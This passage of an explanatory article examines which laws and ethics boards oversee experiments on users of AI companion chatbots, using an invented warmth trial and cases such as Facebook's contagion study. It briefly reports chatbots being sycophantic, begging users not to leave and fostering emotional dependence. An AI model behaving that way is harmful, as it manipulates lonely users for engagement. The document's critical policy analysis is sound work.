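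Techdirt's argument is convincing for soft drinks but less so for Facebook, which published its experiment in a scientific journal as a finding about human emotion. The invented trial could count as research or as product testing. If the company wants to know whether warmth makes people dependent, it is doing research, but it could avoid that label by saying that it only wants to choose between two versions and will publish nothing. A law based on this distinction is stricter with companies that publish their findings than with those that don't.

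It is also debatable whether a company in California conducts research in Maryland when it changes a chatbot that someone in Maryland is using. The state's summary of the law refers to research "conducted in Maryland". If the app's users were spread across the United States in proportion to population, about 70 of the 4,000 participants would live in the state.

### When a companion becomes a medical device

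In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA's rules on ethics boards and consent then apply to clinical studies of it, whoever funds them. If the device poses a significant risk, the company must also get the FDA's permission before starting the study.

The way the invented company markets its chatbot strongly affects whether anyone reviews the experiment. The company can stay outside these rules by selling the chatbot for companionship. Even a promise to make users feel less lonely would probably count as a general wellness claim, because loneliness isn't a disease. If the company advertised the same chatbot as a treatment for depression, it would need an ethics board for the same four-week trial.

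### How company data becomes research

Companies sometimes seek review when the law doesn't require it, especially if they want to publish. *Exploring Ethics* (Yourell, McAlister and colleagues, 2025), a guide for digital health companies, notes that scientific journals typically require an ethics board's approval. However, a journal editor sees the paper only after the experiment is over. Journals and other institutions can also leave the checking to one another. Grimmelmann and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry sent complaints about the Facebook study to the journal, OHRP and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because responsibility was "diffused", as they wrote in *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (The Laboratorium, 2014).

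The simplest way for a company to get approval is to hire a commercial ethics board, which reviews studies for a fee. OpenAI and MIT applied jointly to one, WCG, for their trial of ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues asked participants for explicit consent to analyse their individual data and conversations, and OpenAI removed personal details from the chats before MIT received them. The researchers listed sources of mental health support in the consent form and after every survey. They watched for extreme daily use but found none.

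A board can check all of this in a plan, but it can't predict who will drop out. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 were left at the end. The researchers excluded, among others, anyone who skipped the daily task for three days in a row, so a person who stopped because the chatbot upset them would have disappeared from the results. A board would learn about such people only if it asked for reports on those who left.

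Commercial review boards depend on fees from the companies they review. Yourell and colleagues advise companies to compare boards on speed, cost, and experience with the relevant kind of research. This is sensible advice, but it gives boards a reason to avoid awkward questions about attachment that would slow the review. The risk is limited, because a board that approved everything would soon lose the reputation its customers pay for.

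A university partner can bring in a review board that doesn't depend on the company's fees, but only if the university is "engaged" in the research. According to HHS, this generally means its staff collect data by interacting with participants, receive private information that identifies them, or obtain their consent. An academic who helps design an experiment and then sees only anonymous results does none of these things, which is why Cornell did not have to review the Facebook study.

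Even when a university's board reviews an experiment, users may never hear about it. Over five years, LinkedIn varied how it recommended new contacts to about 20 million people, to learn which kinds of contact help people find jobs. MIT's board approved the study, but nobody told the users. The Hastings Center's *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent* objected that people should at least know they are research subjects, and that the researchers could have debriefed them afterwards. *United in Big Data*, a survey of researchers, describes complaints that companies face looser rules than universities, and concern that critics will see partnerships between the two as a way around the universities' rules.

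A company can also collect data in its ordinary business and let researchers analyse them later. McAlister, Jewell and Huberty (2026) analysed such data in *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health*, a study of users of Mental, an AI therapy app aimed mainly at men. The commercial review board BRANY exempted the study as an analysis of existing data. The researchers therefore didn't have to ask users for consent to the research, and they note that users had acknowledged the app's data practices in its terms of service.

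But the company had collected some of these "existing" data only that winter. Between 16 February and 18 March 2026, it ran a survey of more than 80 questions, including standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety. It emailed users up to three times and offered them a $20 gift card. Because the company ran the survey as "routine business operations" and removed names before the analysis, the answers could count as existing data.

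A voluntary survey carries little risk, and a board might well have approved it with a short consent form. But in one of the four user groups the researchers identified, the average depression score was 10.6, and clinicians usually treat 10 as the threshold for moderate depression. Under an exemption for existing data, no board has to ask what the company will do for a user who turns out to be severely depressed, and researchers can't help if they don't know who gave which answer.

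McAlister and Huberty had also helped write the guide by Yourell and colleagues. It warns that a privacy policy generally doesn't give permission for research unless the company explicitly informs users and obtains their clear consent. But the guide also says a clear policy can support a request to skip individual consent in some low-risk studies, so the Mental study doesn't flatly contradict it.

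The same approach works for experiments. *The Upworthy Research Archive* contains 32,487 experiments that the media company Upworthy ran, mostly to find out which headlines people click on. Cornell's ethics board decided that US research rules didn't cover the archive, because it contains no information about individuals and Upworthy had run the tests alone several years earlier. That seems right for headlines, but neither reason depends on headlines being harmless. If the invented company ran its trial as a product test and later gave academics the average scores for each arm, a board could reach the same decision for the same reasons, even if dozens of users had become dependent on its chatbot.

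### Review inside the company

Only a company's own staff can catch every experiment, including those nobody plans to publish. After the 2014 scandal over its emotional contagion study, Facebook announced closer review of research on particular groups or on deeply personal matters such as emotions. It set up a panel of senior researchers and staff from its engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams, and began to train employees in research ethics. Two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the process in a 2016 law review article. Reviewers considered a study's benefits, its possible harms, whether it matched what people expect of Facebook, and how well it protected their information. Reviewers would probably have raised some hard questions about the emotional contagion study, but Facebook's own employees would have answered them, and the company didn't promise to ask users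 for consent.

AI companies have published little about who approves tests on their live products. Google DeepMind has a Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee and Microsoft Research has its own ethics board, but both are known mainly from published studies with recruited volunteers. OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update describes automated evaluations, expert testers and A/B tests, but does not mention an ethics board.

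The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, approved the trial of chatbot warmth by Kirk and colleagues through its Responsible Research Process, and a departmental committee at Oxford also approved it. In their paragraph on ethics, the researchers list the safeguards for participants but don't explain who runs the Institute's process or what would lead it to reject a study. The lead researcher belonged to both institutions, so each reviewed the work of one of its own people, though neither stood to make money from a warmer chatbot.

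Internal reviewers know the product. An outside board might approve a plan to make a chatbot's replies "more supportive" without realising that this also makes it more sycophantic, whereas a colleague who has seen earlier versions might spot the problem at once. Internal reviewers can also answer the same day. But their knowledge protects users only if they can stop a launch, and OpenAI overruled the expert testers who felt that something was slightly off.

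The objection that review takes too long is weaker for long trials. Even if a board took a month, that would be a modest delay for a trial whose four waves take at least 16 weeks. The objection is stronger against outside review of every small test. A company with thousands of tests needs insiders to decide which ones go to a board. The system is probably most likely to fail at this step, because someone with a deadline may decide that a warmer companion is a minor change of tone. In a 2015 law article that AcaWiki summarizes, Grimmelmann proposed review boards partly so that companies would at least know what research their employees were doing on users.

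### The DETOUR Act

The most direct attempt to regulate such experiments in the United States was the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act, or DETOUR Act. Senators first introduced it in 2019 and brought back a revised version in July 2023. The U.S. Senate's *DETOUR Act* (2023) covers behavioural or psychological experiments with interventions designed "to alter or manipulate the emotions of users". A large platform that ran one would have had to:

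- get express consent from each participant, which agreeing to general terms of service doesn't count as and which children and teenagers can't give
- tell participants the general purpose of the research at least every 90 days
- tell the public, equally often, about any such experiments meant to increase engagement or turn users into customers
- let participants opt out later, and delete data it had gathered without consent
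- set up an independent review board with the power to change or reject any such experiment, and register it with the FTC, including its members' pay and conflicts of interest

Facebook could not have run its 2012 experiment under these rules without asking people first.

The main objection was that the bill covered too much. American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* criticised an earlier version for defining experiments so broadly that it would have included ordinary A/B tests. Google alone ran 7,000 of these in 2011. If platforms had to announce every small change to their spam filters, spammers could learn to get around them. The 2023 version largely fixes this problem, because a spam filter isn't designed to alter anyone's emotions, but it leaves another of the group's complaints unaddressed. There was no definition of "authenticated users", whose number determines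 whether a platform is large enough to be covered.

For companion chatbots, the bill's biggest gap is that it covers only services with more than 100 million users in a 30-day period, fifty times as many as the invented company has. ChatGPT would probably qualify, but people can be much more attached to a small app. The definition also depends on what the experimenter intends. A company that tested clingy farewells could say it wanted longer chats and had no particular emotion in mind.

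The review board would have been less independent than its name suggests, since the platform would have designated it. The senators' bill would have partly addressed this by requiring the FTC to write rules against improper influence within two years. AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct, as it expired with the 118th Congress in January 2025.

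### Laws on chatbots and personal data

Legislators have since passed laws on companion chatbots, and the EU has rules on manipulation, testing and personal data. The table shows that these laws and rules barely cover the approval of experiments.

| Law | Applies from | Main requirement | Must anyone outside the company approve the invented trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | May 2018 | A legal basis for using personal data, with stricter conditions for health data | Not normally |
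| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | February 2025 | No manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | No |
| EU AI Act, real-world testing | August 2026 | Consent and an authority's approval for tests of certain high-risk systems | Only if the companion is high-risk |
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | A plan for responding to suicidal users, and regular reminders that the companion isn't human | No |
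| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Similar duties, with extra protection for minors | No |
| Washington State's HB 2225 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with limits on manipulating minors into longer use | No |

The EU's ban on manipulation is the rule most likely to affect what a company may test. It covers AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, so a company couldn't avoid the ban by calling its product an experiment. A companion chatbot that begs lonely users not to leave might be illegal, while one that says it looks forward to hearing from them probably isn't, at least at first. If the first wave of an experiment showed a clear rise in dependence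 and the company continued anyway, it would find it harder to argue that significant harm was unlikely.

The AI Act's rules on real-world testing resemble an ethics review. The company has to submit a plan to a national authority, obtain informed consent and let people withdraw at any time. But these rules cover only tests of systems on the Act's high-risk list, such as software for hiring or for marking exams. A text-based companion chatbot isn't on the list, though a companion that infers users' emotions from their voices might be.

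Under data protection law, the company would normally need explicit consent to use people's questionnaire answers about depression, because these are health data. It would probably also have to assess in writing the risks of using the data, but it would do this itself and have to consult the regulator only if it couldn't reduce a high risk. A company could follow these rules and still make users emotionally dependent on its chatbot. British law has much the same rules, and the UK has no general law requiring an ethics committee to approve a private company's behavioural research.

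The American state laws set minimum standards for both arms of a trial. This can protect participants, since a company can't switch off its response to suicidal users in one arm. It also makes some useful experiments harder. In New York, a company couldn't randomly withhold reminders that a companion isn't human to test whether they reduce attachment. Vermont's 2026 law on mental health advice likewise regulates what an AI may tell people without a professional's involvement, but doesn't set up a review of experiments.

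The FTC could act without a new law, because it already has the power to pursue unfair and deceptive business practices. Grimmelmann has argued that experimenting on users without telling them may be such a practice. In September 2025, the commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots for harm. Such an inquiry can reveal bad experiments, but it can't protect the people who have already been in them.

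### Who would have to approve the invented trial?

The answer depends on money, marketing and partners more than on what happens to the 4,000 users.

| How the company runs the trial | Who has to approve it in the United States |
|---|---|
| Alone, with its own money | Nobody outside the company in most states; possibly an ethics board if the trial counts as research conducted in Maryland |
| Alone, with a federal research grant | An ethics board |
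| Alone, to show that the companion treats depression | An ethics board, and also the FDA if the risk is significant |
| With a university that receives only anonymous results | Possibly nobody, unless the university's own policy requires a review |
| With a university whose staff ask for consent or see identifiable data | Normally the university's ethics board, or an outside board that it relies on |

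In the last case, if no federal money is involved, the requirement for review would usually come from the university's own policy. The university's review board could insist on a consent form, a monitoring board and a stopping rule as conditions of taking part. If the company found these conditions excessive, it could drop the university and run the same trial alone.
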